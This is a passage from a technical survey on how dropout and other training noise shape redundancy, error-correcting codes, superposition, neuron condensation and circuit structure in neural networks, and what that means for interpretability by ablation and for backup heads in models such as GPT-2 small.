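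At ordinary learning rates, dropout in this limit becomes equivalent to computing the output and gradient with every unit present, then applying suitably enlarged updates to a random subset of the units. Because no unit is ever missing when the network computes its output, this procedure does not reward the network for tolerating the loss of one. In an experiment with 4,000 hidden units and two classes of handwritten digits, the procedure performed almost as well as dropout. A benefit from dropout is therefore not evidence that a network has learned to withstand missing units.

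The theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer, in which thousands of units start out with small and similar roles. It gives little guidance about deep networks, or about a layer where a few components contribute most of the output.

### Copies or a backup

Units in the same layer work in parallel, so none of them can respond when dropout removes another, but a later layer can. In a transformer, for example, a later layer reads the residual stream and might supply a missing signal.

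To compare the two arrangements, suppose that the output needs a signal of size 1, that dropout removes each unit with probability 0.1, and that the surviving activations are not rescaled. Three designs all produce the correct signal when nothing is missing:

- **One unit.** The signal is absent 10% of the time, with a squared error of 1. The expected squared error is 0.1.
- **Two half-strength copies.** Exactly one copy is missing 18% of the time, with an error of 0.5 and a squared error of 0.25. Both are missing 1% of the time, with a squared error of 1. The expected squared error is 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.055.
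- **One unit and a later backup.** The backup detects whether the first unit's signal is present and replaces all of it if not. The signal is lost only when dropout removes both units, which happens 1% of the time. The expected squared error is 0.01.

With the same number of units, a backup reduces the error far more than copying does. Even if training can choose the best strength for each copy, it takes eleven copies to reduce the error to 0.01.

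In principle, such a backup is simple to build. A ReLU unit in a later layer could take the same input as the first unit, subtract the first unit's output, and pass on the remainder. The backup then outputs nothing while the first unit is working, and supplies the full signal when dropout removes it. Training could therefore favor backups as well as shared codes in layered networks.

Training might not produce backups, however. Splitting a unit leaves the weight decay penalty unchanged, while a full-strength backup at least doubles it and needs further weights to detect that the first unit is missing. The evidence must also still be available in the later layer. The backup in this example would learn slowly because a silent ReLU unit passes on no gradient. Its weights would receive updates only in the 9% of training steps when dropout removed the first unit and kept the backup.

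The comparison also assumes that dropout removes a whole component. If dropout instead zeroes individual numbers within an attention head's output, the head's whole signal will almost never disappear at once. Training would then favor spreading information across those numbers over building a second head that takes over only when the first fails.

These calculations show that under dropout both copies and backups can have a lower expected loss than a single unit. They do not show which design gradient descent will find. Experiments are needed to determine whether dropout ties features to individual neurons or spreads them out.

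### Error correction without injected noise

A separate argument, from singular learning theory, suggests that learning could favour error correction even without added noise during training. Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings make the same predictions, as is typical of neural networks. It concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting according to how well it explains the data. A region of settings can be probable because its settings fit the data well, or because many of them fit almost as well as the best one.

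The learning coefficient, λ, describes the volume of settings near a solution whose loss is within a small amount δ of the minimum. As δ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to δ^λ, so a smaller λ means that more nearby settings are almost as good as the solution.

Suppose that only one parameter matters, and that changing it by ε raises the loss by ε². The parameter can then change by at most √δ, so λ is 1/2. Each further parameter that matters in this way adds 1/2 to λ, and a parameter with no effect adds nothing, so in simple models λ is half the number of parameters that matter. If the loss rises only as ε⁴, a single parameter can change by up to δ^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. If δ is one millionth, the parameter can change by up to 0.001 in the first case and about 0.03 in the second.

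The coefficient matters because of a formula by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. After n training examples, the probability of a small region around a solution is approximately proportional to exp(−F), where

F = nL + λ log n

plus smaller terms, and L is the solution's average loss on the examples. When two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller λ becomes more probable as n grows. For a difference of 1/4 and 10,000 examples, the ratio is 10,000^(1/4), or 10, if the smaller terms are ignored.

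*Programs as Singularities*, by Daniel Murfet and Will Troiani, applies this theory to inferring the code of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, from examples of its inputs and outputs. A universal machine runs each candidate by reading its code from a tape. Codes are made of discrete symbols, so a single code has no volume around it. To create that volume, the paper also allows noisy codes, in which the universal machine misreads a symbol with a small probability ε. It samples the symbol afresh at each reading, so it can misread the symbol once and read it correctly the next time. The solutions are ordinary programs with ε = 0, and the noisy codes are their neighbours.

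In most programs, a single misreading of an important symbol can make the output wrong. The probability of a wrong answer is then proportional to ε, and the loss grows as the square of that probability, ε². Such a symbol adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient.

Now suppose that the program gives the right answer despite up to s misreadings of the symbol. A wrong answer requires at least s + 1 misreadings, so its probability is of order ε^(s+1) or smaller. An elementary version of the argument uses only a weaker bound, that the loss is of order ε^(s+2) or smaller, so the symbol contributes at most 1/(s + 2). Squaring the error probability gives a loss of order ε^(2(s+1)) or smaller and a tighter limit of 1/(2(s + 1)). For s = 1 the two limits are 1/3 and 1/4, and for s = 0 both are 1/2.

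For example, a program might take a majority vote over three runs of the same calculation. If each misreading spoils only one run, the vote is wrong with a probability of about 3ε², as in von Neumann's scheme with a perfect voter. The loss is then proportional to ε⁴, so the symbol contributes 1/4 to the learning coefficient. Bayesian learning would favour a program that corrects its errors over one that doesn't, if the two are equally accurate and otherwise alike.

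*Programs as Singularities* states the result for a chosen set of d possible reading errors. If a program gives the right answer despite any combination of up to C of them, its learning coefficient in the model restricted to these errors is at most

d / (2(C + 1))

compared with a general limit of d/2. The set has to exclude some errors, because no program can correct a mistake in the final step that writes its answer. Von Neumann's machines have the same weakness in their last gate.

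The paper's worked example is a small machine that accepts a string if it contains the letter A. Its code allows 30 kinds of error, 24 of which never change the answer on strings of one or two letters when they occur singly. With these 24 errors and C = 1, the limit is 6 instead of 12. Most of these errors are harmless because they affect instructions that the machine never reaches on these inputs, or symbols that it never reads again. This kind of irrelevance lowers the learning coefficient in the same way as real error correction, so a low value is not evidence of redundancy.

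Error correction also needs extra code, which raises the coefficient. Suppose that a majority vote reduces the contribution of each symbol in a 100-symbol program from 1/2 to 1/4, and that the contributions add up. This lowers the coefficient by 25, but 50 extra symbols contributing 1/2 each would cancel the reduction. The vote therefore lowers the coefficient overall only if the code for repeating the calculation and counting the votes is shorter than 50 symbols. *Programs as Singularities* leaves open whether error correction can lower the coefficient overall when the universal machine can also misread the code that does the correcting.

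The saving may be harder to achieve in a neural network. A Turing machine can run the same code three times, so repetition takes time but little extra code. In an ordinary feedforward network, each weight acts once at a given position in a single pass, so repeating a calculation generally requires a second set of weights. The coefficient also depends on which errors the model allows and on how the universal machine executes the code, and there is no standard way to translate either into a network.

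The largest gap is between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. Bayesian learning compares all parameter settings at once and accounts for the volume around each solution. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point, and nobody has proved that it also favors error correction. *Programs as Singularities* presents the extension from Turing machines to neural networks as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis held and gradient descent behaved like Bayesian learning in this respect, backup heads could develop without any noise in training. That would be a possible explanation, alongside counterweights, for self-repair in models trained without dropout.

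## How noise in training changes a hidden layer's code

A hidden layer represents each input as a pattern of activations, and these patterns make up the layer's code. In a redundant code, the patterns for different inputs differ in many units, so losing a few units doesn't turn one pattern into another. The mathematical arguments don't establish whether gradient descent finds such codes. Researchers have tested this by varying the noise in training and measuring the code.

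### Units that misfire

In an early test, *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes* (1992), Judd and Munro trained small networks on the encoder task, in which exactly one input unit is active and the network has to activate the matching output unit. All information about the input must pass through the hidden layer. Four binary hidden units would be enough to distinguish 16 inputs, because they have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Judd and Munro used 30, and during training each hidden unit misfired with a fixed probability. A misfire reversed the sign of the unit's output, which normally lay between −1 and 1.

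A reversed signal is harder to correct than the zero that dropout produces, because it looks like an ordinary signal. If any two patterns differ in at least d units, a decoder can correct any number of reversals below d/2. It can correct up to d − 1 missing units if their positions are known. At a fault rate of 0.1, three of the 30 units misfire at once on average, and correcting three reversals requires patterns that differ in at least seven units.

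Judd and Munro varied the fault rate from 0 to 0.4 and averaged the results over 100 networks at each rate. Both the average and the smallest distance between patterns grew with the fault rate. Above 0.25, the smallest distance lay between two theoretical bounds for 16 patterns on 30 units. Some code is certain to achieve the lower bound, due to Gilbert, and no code can exceed the upper bound, due to Elias. Training without faults left the patterns closer together than they needed to be.

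The wider spacing made the networks more robust. In a test with eight inputs, networks trained at higher fault rates gave more correct answers when units misfired during use. Networks trained with fault rates between 0.05 and 0.15 also converged faster than those trained with none. When one input occurred more often than the others, or was the only one that triggered misfires, protecting its pattern was more useful, and that pattern moved further from the rest.

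In another experiment, six hidden units formed two groups of three, and at most one unit in each group could misfire at a time. Under this noise, four inputs can still be told apart if their patterns are 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111. Each group then holds three copies of one bit, as in von Neumann's threefold copying. If any two of the six units could misfire, only two inputs could be told apart. A single layer of threshold units cannot decode the four-pattern code, but a network with an extra, reliable layer of two units learned the code through gradient descent, without any instruction to make copies.

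These networks had far more hidden units than the task required, so redundancy took almost no capacity away from the task. It takes away more in a layer that needs most of its capacity.

### Dropout across many layers

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculated how much redundancy helps when a signal passes through many layers with dropout. Let C be the most information that a layer could carry without noise, D the fraction of neurons that dropout removes, and N the number of layers. A dense code with no redundancy loses a fraction D of its information at every layer. After N layers, what remains is about

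C(1 − D)^N

If the network instead uses a redundant code and repairs the damage at each layer, it can carry about C(1 − D) through all the layers. For D = 0.1 and 12 layers, the dense code retains 0.9¹², or about 0.28, of the original capacity, while the corrected code retains 0.9. The advantage of error correction comes entirely from depth, since the two codes retain the same capacity in a single layer.

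The proof treats dropout as a channel that erases symbols. If a neuron never outputs exactly zero while it is present, a zero means dropout has removed it, and a fraction 1 − D of the information gets through. ReLU neurons often output zero even when present, which makes erasures harder to recognise. The formula for the dense code also assumes that all information passes through every dropout layer. In a transformer, the residual stream can carry an early layer's output past the later layers, so the loss need not compound from layer to layer.

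To test whether training produces such a code, Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network to preserve its input despite dropout, and estimated how much information about the input remained in each layer. After training, the information no longer decayed exponentially with depth, so the network had learned some form of error correction through gradient descent in this simple task.

They also looked for redundancy in a network that processes images, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. If 100 neurons carry 100 independent signals of equal strength, the variance spreads evenly over 100 directions. If they carry ten signals, each copied into ten neurons, all the variance lies in ten directions. A steep fall in variance from one direction to the next may therefore indicate redundancy.

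The network was an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Marshall and Kirchner built it from ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and trained it on small photographs with dropout rates of up to 80%. Higher dropout generally made the variance fall faster, and in the middle and later layers the fall became more like a step. They interpret the step as a sign of error correction. However, they did not identify the code, and the step was less sharp than a linear error-correcting code would produce.

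The same spectrum could arise without redundancy. If 90 of the 100 neurons were inactive and the other ten each carried a separate signal, the variance would also lie in ten directions. Marshall and Kirchner measured GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, and found that the variance fell slowly in every layer. They had no versions trained at different dropout rates to compare, so their measurements don't show how dropout affects the spectrum in language models.

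### Measuring redundancy directly

*Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (Proca, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure that can distinguish copied signals from silent neurons. It divides the information that a group of neurons provides about a target into parts, including redundant information, which is available from any one of several neurons, and synergistic information, which is available only from several neurons together.

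Proca and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons on one of two tasks. In COPY, the output repeats the first of two input bits and ignores the second. In XOR, the output indicates whether the two bits differ, so the network has to combine them. They trained 20 networks for each condition, with dropout rates between 0 and 50%. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks. On COPY, it also reduced the irrelevant information that the networks took from the input, so they represented less information but represented the relevant part more redundantly.

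Proca and colleagues then permanently removed neurons from the trained networks. COPY networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their neurons were gone. XOR networks trained with dropout could lose many of their least synergistic neurons, but they failed quickly when the most synergistic ones, which combined the two inputs, were removed first. Removing neurons could therefore still reveal some of the important ones, despite the redundancy.

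A network can also be redundant without spreading each feature over many neurons. With 20% dropout, a feature spread evenly over a large group loses about a fifth of its signal at every step, while a feature held by a single neuron is intact 80% of the time and disappears the other 20%. Which is better depends on how well later layers cope with a weakened signal. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) tested this by training at least 220 networks at each of five dropout rates from 0 to 90%. The average number of local codes, in which one neuron represents a whole class of inputs, generally rose with the dropout rate, but some networks at every rate had almost none. According to the paper, duplicate local codes for the same class would give further protection.

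A feature spread over 50 neurons is hard to find by looking at single neurons, but one with three dedicated neurons is easy to find, even if ablating only one of the three has little effect.

### More redundancy, less superposition

Features can also share neurons through superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This makes individual neurons hard to interpret, because each one responds to several unrelated features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that dropout reduces superposition, although one might expect an increase if dropout spreads features across more neurons.

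They counted features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a candidate feature. If feature i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activation, the number of effective features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Four features with equal shares give an F of 4, but if one has a share of 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is only about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition, and a value above 1 means that features must overlap.

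Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three tasks at once, each of which was to compute the parity of four bits. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 90% in steps of 10 points, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%, and most sharply in the narrowest networks.

An informal experiment gave similar results with toy autoencoders that had to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were rarely active, autoencoders trained without dropout represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. With dropout in the two-dimensional layer, the autoencoders never represented all five, and the features they did represent lay in opposite pairs along the neurons' axes. However, when features were frequently active and differed in importance, dropout led to weak representations of the less important ones, which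 allowed slightly more overlap.

Redundancy can rise while superposition falls, because a feature copied into more neurons is still a single direction and doesn't increase F. Suppose a layer of 64 neurons holds 64 features, one per neuron. If dropout leads each feature to occupy two neurons and the features still don't overlap, the layer has room for only 32 features, so F halves.

Less superposition doesn't necessarily make single neurons easier to read. If one neuron carries the sum of two unrelated features, A and B, and another carries their difference, both neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. But the two features have perpendicular directions, so there is no superposition. Marshall and Kirchner argue that dropout discourages codes with one feature per neuron, and it could do so while also reducing superposition.

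Bereska and colleagues propose that the networks kept fewer features because redundancy made each feature need more neurons. Narrow networks lost more features, which fits this explanation. However, they did not measure how many neurons each feature occupied, so the link between redundancy and fewer features remains untested. Accuracy fell along with the number of features, so some networks may simply have learned less.

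The toy autoencoders provide some evidence against that alternative. With 20 features and five dimensions, 40% dropout also made reconstruction worse. But an autoencoder trained without dropout to the same level of performance still had much more superposition, so poorer performance doesn't explain the difference in this case.

A better test would use features whose properties the researcher knows in advance. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, did this for adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause large errors. The model compressed 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak by design, into 20 dimensions. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. A comparable test of the dropout explanation would also count the neurons each surviving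 feature occupied as the dropout rate increased.

### Duplicates that simplify the network

Dropout can also turn neurons into near-duplicates by aligning their incoming weights, an effect called condensation. In *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) fitted a curve with a network of 1,000 hidden neurons, starting from weights that barely changed when the network was trained without dropout. With dropout, the weights gathered along a few directions, so many neurons computed nearly the same thing. Noise from training on two examples at a time did not have this effect, so not every kind of noise causes condensation.

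The cause is the variance penalty from the splitting calculation, which is proportional to the sum of the neurons' squared contributions. Suppose two ReLU neurons together have to output 4 on one training example and 2 on another. If each neuron handles one example, their contributions are (4, 0) and (0, 2), and the squares sum to 20. If each contributes (2, 1), the squares sum to 10. Dropout therefore favours two neurons that do the same thing over two that specialise. When Zhang and Xu added this penalty to the loss of a network trained without dropout, the neurons condensed.

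Zhang and Xu also prove a result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a one-dimensional input. The output of such a network is a line with bends, one from each neuron. Suppose the network fits the data perfectly, but two neurons facing the same way have bends at different places between the same two neighbouring data points, away from the ends of the data. A tiny change to the weights can then lower the dropout penalty without spoiling the fit, so the solution is not yet optimal. The effect depends on the data, and networks trained with dropout on a single data point did not condense.

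In larger networks, Zhang and Xu counted the distinct directions among a layer's incoming weights, treating closely aligned weights as one direction. When they trained ResNet-18 to classify photographs, dropout lowered the ratio of distinct directions to neurons.

Aligned neurons are duplicates, yet they make the network equivalent to a smaller one. If two ReLU neurons have incoming weights in the same direction, a single neuron can replace them. For instance,

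2·ReLU(3z) + ReLU(z) = 7·ReLU(z)

A layer of 1,000 neurons that point in four directions is equivalent to a layer of four neurons. This may make the network easier to interpret, as long as the researcher first identifies which neurons share a direction. Ablating all the neurons in one such group would then reveal what the group does.

The smaller effective size could also explain part of dropout's benefit. Zhang and Xu trained a network of 1,000 neurons to imitate a teacher network of two neurons, which has six adjustable parameters. The large network generalised well with dropout once it had more than six examples, but badly without it.

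In practice, the simplification is seldom complete. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) reports that networks are not always extremely condensed, and that merging neurons that are only partly aligned can harm performance. Alignment also varies between layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on a large set of photographs, the last convolutional layer was clearly condensed, but the first was not.

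Xu and colleagues describe how networks can also condense without dropout when they start from very small weights, because many neurons follow the same dynamics early in training and end up in the same few directions. In transformers that learned to combine simple arithmetic functions, they report that alignment became stronger as the starting weights became smaller. Duplicate neurons in a trained model are therefore not evidence that dropout produced them.

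### Redundancy and modularity

A network would also be easier to interpret if its parts formed modules, groups that do separate jobs. Several experiments found that dropout makes networks look more modular. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) divided trained networks into groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. Networks trained with dropout divided more cleanly on all three image datasets, and their scores barely overlapped with those of networks trained without it.

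Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped hidden units by function, using either their responses to inputs or their effects on outputs. They gave a high modularity score to layers that divided into groups of similar units. Dropout raised the scores greatly, while other kinds of regularisation had modest effects. But a group of near-copies also counts as a module, so a high score can reflect either duplication or a real division of labour. The groups they found from responses to inputs also had little in common with those they found from effects on outputs, which would be surprising if both methods were detecting the same modules.

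Clearer evidence that noise can lead to separate modules comes from a system that learns by evolution. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang studied Boolean networks in *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity* (2023). Each node in these networks is on or off and updates repeatedly according to the states of a few other nodes. Noise flipped each node with a probability of about 1% at every step. An evolutionary procedure mutated the networks and kept those that most often gave the right answer.

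McCourt and colleagues ran 150 populations from random starting points for the simple functions AND and XOR. More than 80% of the resulting networks made errors less often than a single node, and the median error rate was almost ten times lower than a single node's. Most networks used codes in which nearly every node differed between the two possible answers, although the selection procedure did not directly reward such codes.

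McCourt and colleagues then gave networks two independent AND problems to solve at once. With noise, evolution produced two completely separate modules, one for each problem. Without noise, the connections looked random. The researchers suggest that noise favours sparse connections, because errors spread more easily in a densely connected network, and fewer nodes, because each node is another source of error. When they started from a network that already computed a six-bit function, evolution with noise removed many of its nodes.

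In this system, noise therefore produced redundancy within each module and removed unnecessary connections between modules. A researcher would have trouble finding a single node's role by ablation, but would easily see the division between the two problems. The result may not carry over to dropout, because the Boolean networks were noisy during use as well as evolution, and they could correct errors repeatedly because the same nodes updated many times.

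McCourt and colleagues also propose that error correction made evolution more effective. Most mutations ruined a network that had no error-correcting code. Networks with a code were as likely to survive three mutations to their rules as networks without one were to survive a single mutation. Harmless changes could therefore accumulate in networks with a code during the search for improvements. Gradient descent doesn't work by random mutation, so this part of the explanation may not apply to neural networks.

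### From small networks to large ones

There is good evidence that noise in training can produce redundant codes in small networks, but it is a much weaker guide to how redundant a large model will be. Judd and Munro's hidden layers had 26 more units than they needed. But if a language model has more useful features than dimensions, every extra copy of one feature takes space from another. Small experiments can demonstrate this trade-off, but the outcome in a large model depends on how many features it needs and how much each contributes to accuracy.

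The size of these effects can depend on the layer's width. In experiments by Bereska and colleagues, dropout already caused a weaker loss of features with 128 neurons than with 16. This agrees with the mathematical result for very wide layers, and layers in large language models have thousands of neurons.

Width can even reverse an effect. Elimadi's toy model always lost features under adversarial training. Bereska and colleagues found the same in networks with a single layer of 8 to 32 neurons, but in networks with 128 to 512 neurons, adversarial training increased the number of effective features. In a wide version of ResNet-18, the number rose up to fourfold in some of the deeper layers. No comparable reversal is known for dropout, but since narrow networks can mislead about wider ones, its effects at widths of 16 to 128 are an equally uncertain guide to larger networks.

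A network with several hidden layers can repeat a computation in a later layer, a form of redundancy that a network with one hidden layer cannot have. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined networks that add numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. In deeper networks, some neurons in the second layer repeated a computation from the first, which the paper interprets as an error-correcting code. The repetition raises the score of the correct answer in proportion to the number of layers. A higher score lowers the loss with or without noise, so later layers might learn to repeat earlier work even in a network trained without dropout. Measuring the code of one layer at a time would miss this redundancy, because each layer could look efficient by itself.

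## How noise in training changes circuits and stored facts

A redundant code in one layer doesn't guarantee a redundant circuit. If three neurons carry the same feature but the next layer uses only one of them, ablating that neuron still removes the feature from the computation. Bereska and colleagues found that layers lose features under dropout, but this doesn't show which later components use a layer's features. A direct test would be to train networks that differ only in their noise and compare their circuits. There are few such tests, and most use small networks or a kind of noise other than dropout.

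### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. In the basic experiment, each network had two binary inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it learned a logic gate such as XOR. The researchers ran every possible selection of neurons and connections as a network of its own and counted it as a perfect circuit if it gave the right answer on every input. To keep the search manageable, they usually considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network, so the true number of perfect circuits is higher than they reported.

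They then counted the interpretations of each circuit. An interpretation assigns a logic gate to every neuron, and it is valid if some cutoff divides each neuron's activations into 0s and 1s that match its gate. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 for the inputs (0, 0), 0.4 for (0, 1), 0.6 for (1, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). It is an OR gate with a cutoff of 0.2, an AND gate with a cutoff of 0.8, and a copy of the first input with a cutoff of 0.5. The number of interpretations multiplies across neurons, although each gate has to fit the interpretation of the neurons before it. One XOR network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

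Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate values. They tested each possible placement of those values in the network with a form of activation patching, and the network's output had to change exactly as the algorithm's would. They tried two algorithms on the same XOR network, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 placements altogether.

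When the researchers increased the width of the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Some random networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so the problem can arise without training. It also extends beyond logic gates, as the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 valid circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites similar evidence of non-unique circuits in large language models.

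To see whether noise changes these numbers, Méloux and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with Gaussian noise added to the inputs during training.

| Average per network | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Interpretations per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 |
| Total interpretations | 107,000 | 285,000 |
| Algorithms that fit | 2.70 | 2.56 |
| Placements per algorithm | 2.84 | 3.05 |

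Only the changes in the first three rows are statistically significant. It is unclear whether the basic training included noise, because the paper's main text describes it as noisy, while the appendix with this comparison describes it as noise-free.

The number of circuits, meaning subnetworks that can do the task alone, fell by almost half after training with noise. If noise had created spare routes through the network, the number should have risen. This is weak evidence against redundancy, because the count also depends on idle connections. A connection that never affects the answer doubles the number of circuits, since every circuit works with or without it. Noise could therefore have halved the count by making the network use a single idle connection.

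The rise in interpretations is also ambiguous. Noise may have eliminated the smallest circuits and left larger ones, which have exponentially more interpretations. A researcher would then have fewer circuits to choose from but more ways to explain each one. The results could therefore support either the view that noise simplifies a network or the view that it obscures it.

We can also infer little about dropout from the experiment, because dropout removes copies of a neuron independently, whereas noise in an input affects every neuron that receives it. Input noise therefore causes the same error in two copies of a neuron, and averaging them cannot remove it.

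### Input noise and dropout in the same network

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared several kinds of noise in small image classifiers. Each hidden unit in a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. The score that the network gives a class can then be written as

xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ · x)²

where x is the input to the layer and Q is a matrix calculated from the weights. Each vᵢ is a pattern that the layer looks for, and λᵢ is the weight of that pattern for or against the class. Researchers can therefore read the patterns directly from the weights, without ablating anything.

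Adding Gaussian noise to the images had the largest effect. Networks trained on handwritten digits without it relied on stray pixels, while those trained with it relied on patterns that looked more like parts of digits. Noise in the activations had no measurable effect, and neither did dropout, even at rates above 50%. Pearce and colleagues caution that their networks were shallow, and they suspect dropout would matter more in larger networks or ones with less spare capacity.

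This null result suggests that dropout had little effect on which patterns the layer as a whole computes. Dropout may still have changed the individual hidden units, because the method cannot detect copies. Splitting a hidden unit into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, leaves Q exactly the same. Ablation is needed to determine how the layer divides the computation among its units.

### Ablating units in image networks

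*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) runs such a test on a larger image classifier. It compares a standard network with one that had extra dropout in its fifth convolutional layer, which removed half of that layer's units at each training step. Both networks used dropout in two later layers. The paper measures damage as the largest drop in accuracy on any one class after a single unit is ablated.

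The extra dropout greatly reduced both this damage, for all the units in the layer, and the number of units that responded to a recognisable visual concept. The paper's explanation is that dropout scattered the information about each class across many units. However, the experiment doesn't distinguish between units sharing work in normal operation and later layers compensating for damage.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) points out that a network could survive dropout by making just enough copies, then fail when an ablation removes more units than dropout did. Networks that had memorised random labels for handwritten digits lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units reached their dropout rate, but deteriorated soon afterwards. Networks trained on the correct labels withstood larger ablations, and were about equally robust whatever their dropout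 rate. Dropout therefore doesn't always make a network much more fault-tolerant than it would have been without it.

Noise in training can make a pathway more self-contained if it targets components that are given little weight. *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025) studied models in which a router decides how much weight to give each of several subnetworks, called experts. In models trained without dropout, removing the low-weight experts cut accuracy from 98.2% to 15.1%, so experts that looked unimportant were collectively essential. Other models were trained with a form of dropout that mostly removed low-weight experts. At the highest dropout setting, removing the low-weight experts after training cut accuracy only from 86.5% to 77.7%.

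Ordinary dropout can remove any unit, so relying on a single one is risky. Expert dropout mainly removes minor contributors, so the model learns to work without them. This makes a circuit easier to isolate, though in this case it also lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points before any ablation.

### Circuit size after adversarial training

The best-controlled comparison of circuits in a language model uses adversarial training. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained copies of the published GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens in the same order. One copy received ordinary training. The others also learned to predict text correctly after an attack altered the vectors representing the input tokens. All the copies still completed more than 99% of the IOI prompts correctly.

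Elimadi scored the 32,491 connections between components by their estimated effect on the IOI task, then kept only the highest-scoring ones. The remaining connections carried values from a prompt with the names swapped. Faithfulness here is the share of the model's normal preference for the correct name that the kept connections restore. The main comparison gave these circuit sizes:

| Faithfulness required | Connections, ordinary training | Connections, adversarial training |
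|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Adversarial training therefore made the circuit smaller only at high faithfulness thresholds. The fourfold difference at 90% comes from a small gap in performance, since 1,000 connections restored 87% of the preference in one model and 91% in the other. In the adversarially trained model, faithfulness fell from 97% with 2,000 connections to 92% with 4,000, so larger circuits were not always more faithful. But adversarial training also produced smaller circuits at the 90% and 95% thresholds with other attack strengths and in a pair of models trained on different text. Elimadi trained each model only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown, and tested the circuits on one set of 200 prompts.

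A long tail of weak connections might reflect redundancy, but this experiment can't confirm it. Elimadi searched for backups by ablating the main components and checking which others became important. The resulting circuits had only 10 to 14 components and were far below 85% faithful, so they don't explain the difference at 90% and 95% faithfulness. Unlike dropout, adversarial training perturbs the input and leaves every component in place. All the models began as GPT-2 small, so they started with whatever backup heads its original training had produced.

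### Dropout and the editing of facts

Dropout may also affect how a language model stores facts. Researchers tested this by pretraining models at several dropout rates, with each model seeing its training text only once. They used BERT, which fills in missing words, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token. The models performed better without dropout at language modelling, grammar, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only early in training was also worse than not using it.

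The researchers then tried two methods of editing facts in the models. MEND uses an auxiliary network to convert the gradient for a corrected fact into a change to the model's weights. ReFT learns to adjust the model's internal activations and leaves its weights unchanged. MEND was somewhat more successful in models trained without dropout, while ReFT worked equally well in models trained with or without it.

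The proposed explanation is that dropout makes a model store several copies of a fact, so a change to the weights might correct one copy and miss another. ReFT would avoid this problem if it acts after the model has retrieved the fact, because the number of copies would no longer matter. The explanation fits both results, but nobody counted the copies. The models without dropout were also better language models, which could have made their gradients more useful to MEND. A more direct test would locate the components that supply a fact, ablate them one at a time and together, and check whether the models trained with dropout have more backup components.

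### The missing experiment

No published study appears to measure self-repair in language models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout. Wang and colleagues proposed dropout as the cause of backup heads in 2022 and called for more work on their origin. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in the absence of dropout, but their result doesn't show how much dropout adds.

The nearest substitute is a comparison of GPT-2 small with GPT-Neo, a model of similar size trained without dropout. In *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, an online discussion, one participant reports that GPT-Neo still compensates, but less than GPT-2 small. The evidence comes from four heads that help continue repeated sequences of random tokens. Ablating one of them made the predictions worse, while ablating the other three made them better. After the first head was ablated, however, the other three became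 useful, and ablating them made the predictions worse.

GPT-Neo is a poor control for dropout because it differs from GPT-2 small in other ways, any of which could change how much the model compensates. It was trained on different text, and it seems to perform the IOI task largely through its MLPs. Its token vectors also share a large constant offset that later layers must account for. Participants in the discussion also suggest that GPT-Neo's apparent backup heads may mainly serve other functions and help with this task only by chance.

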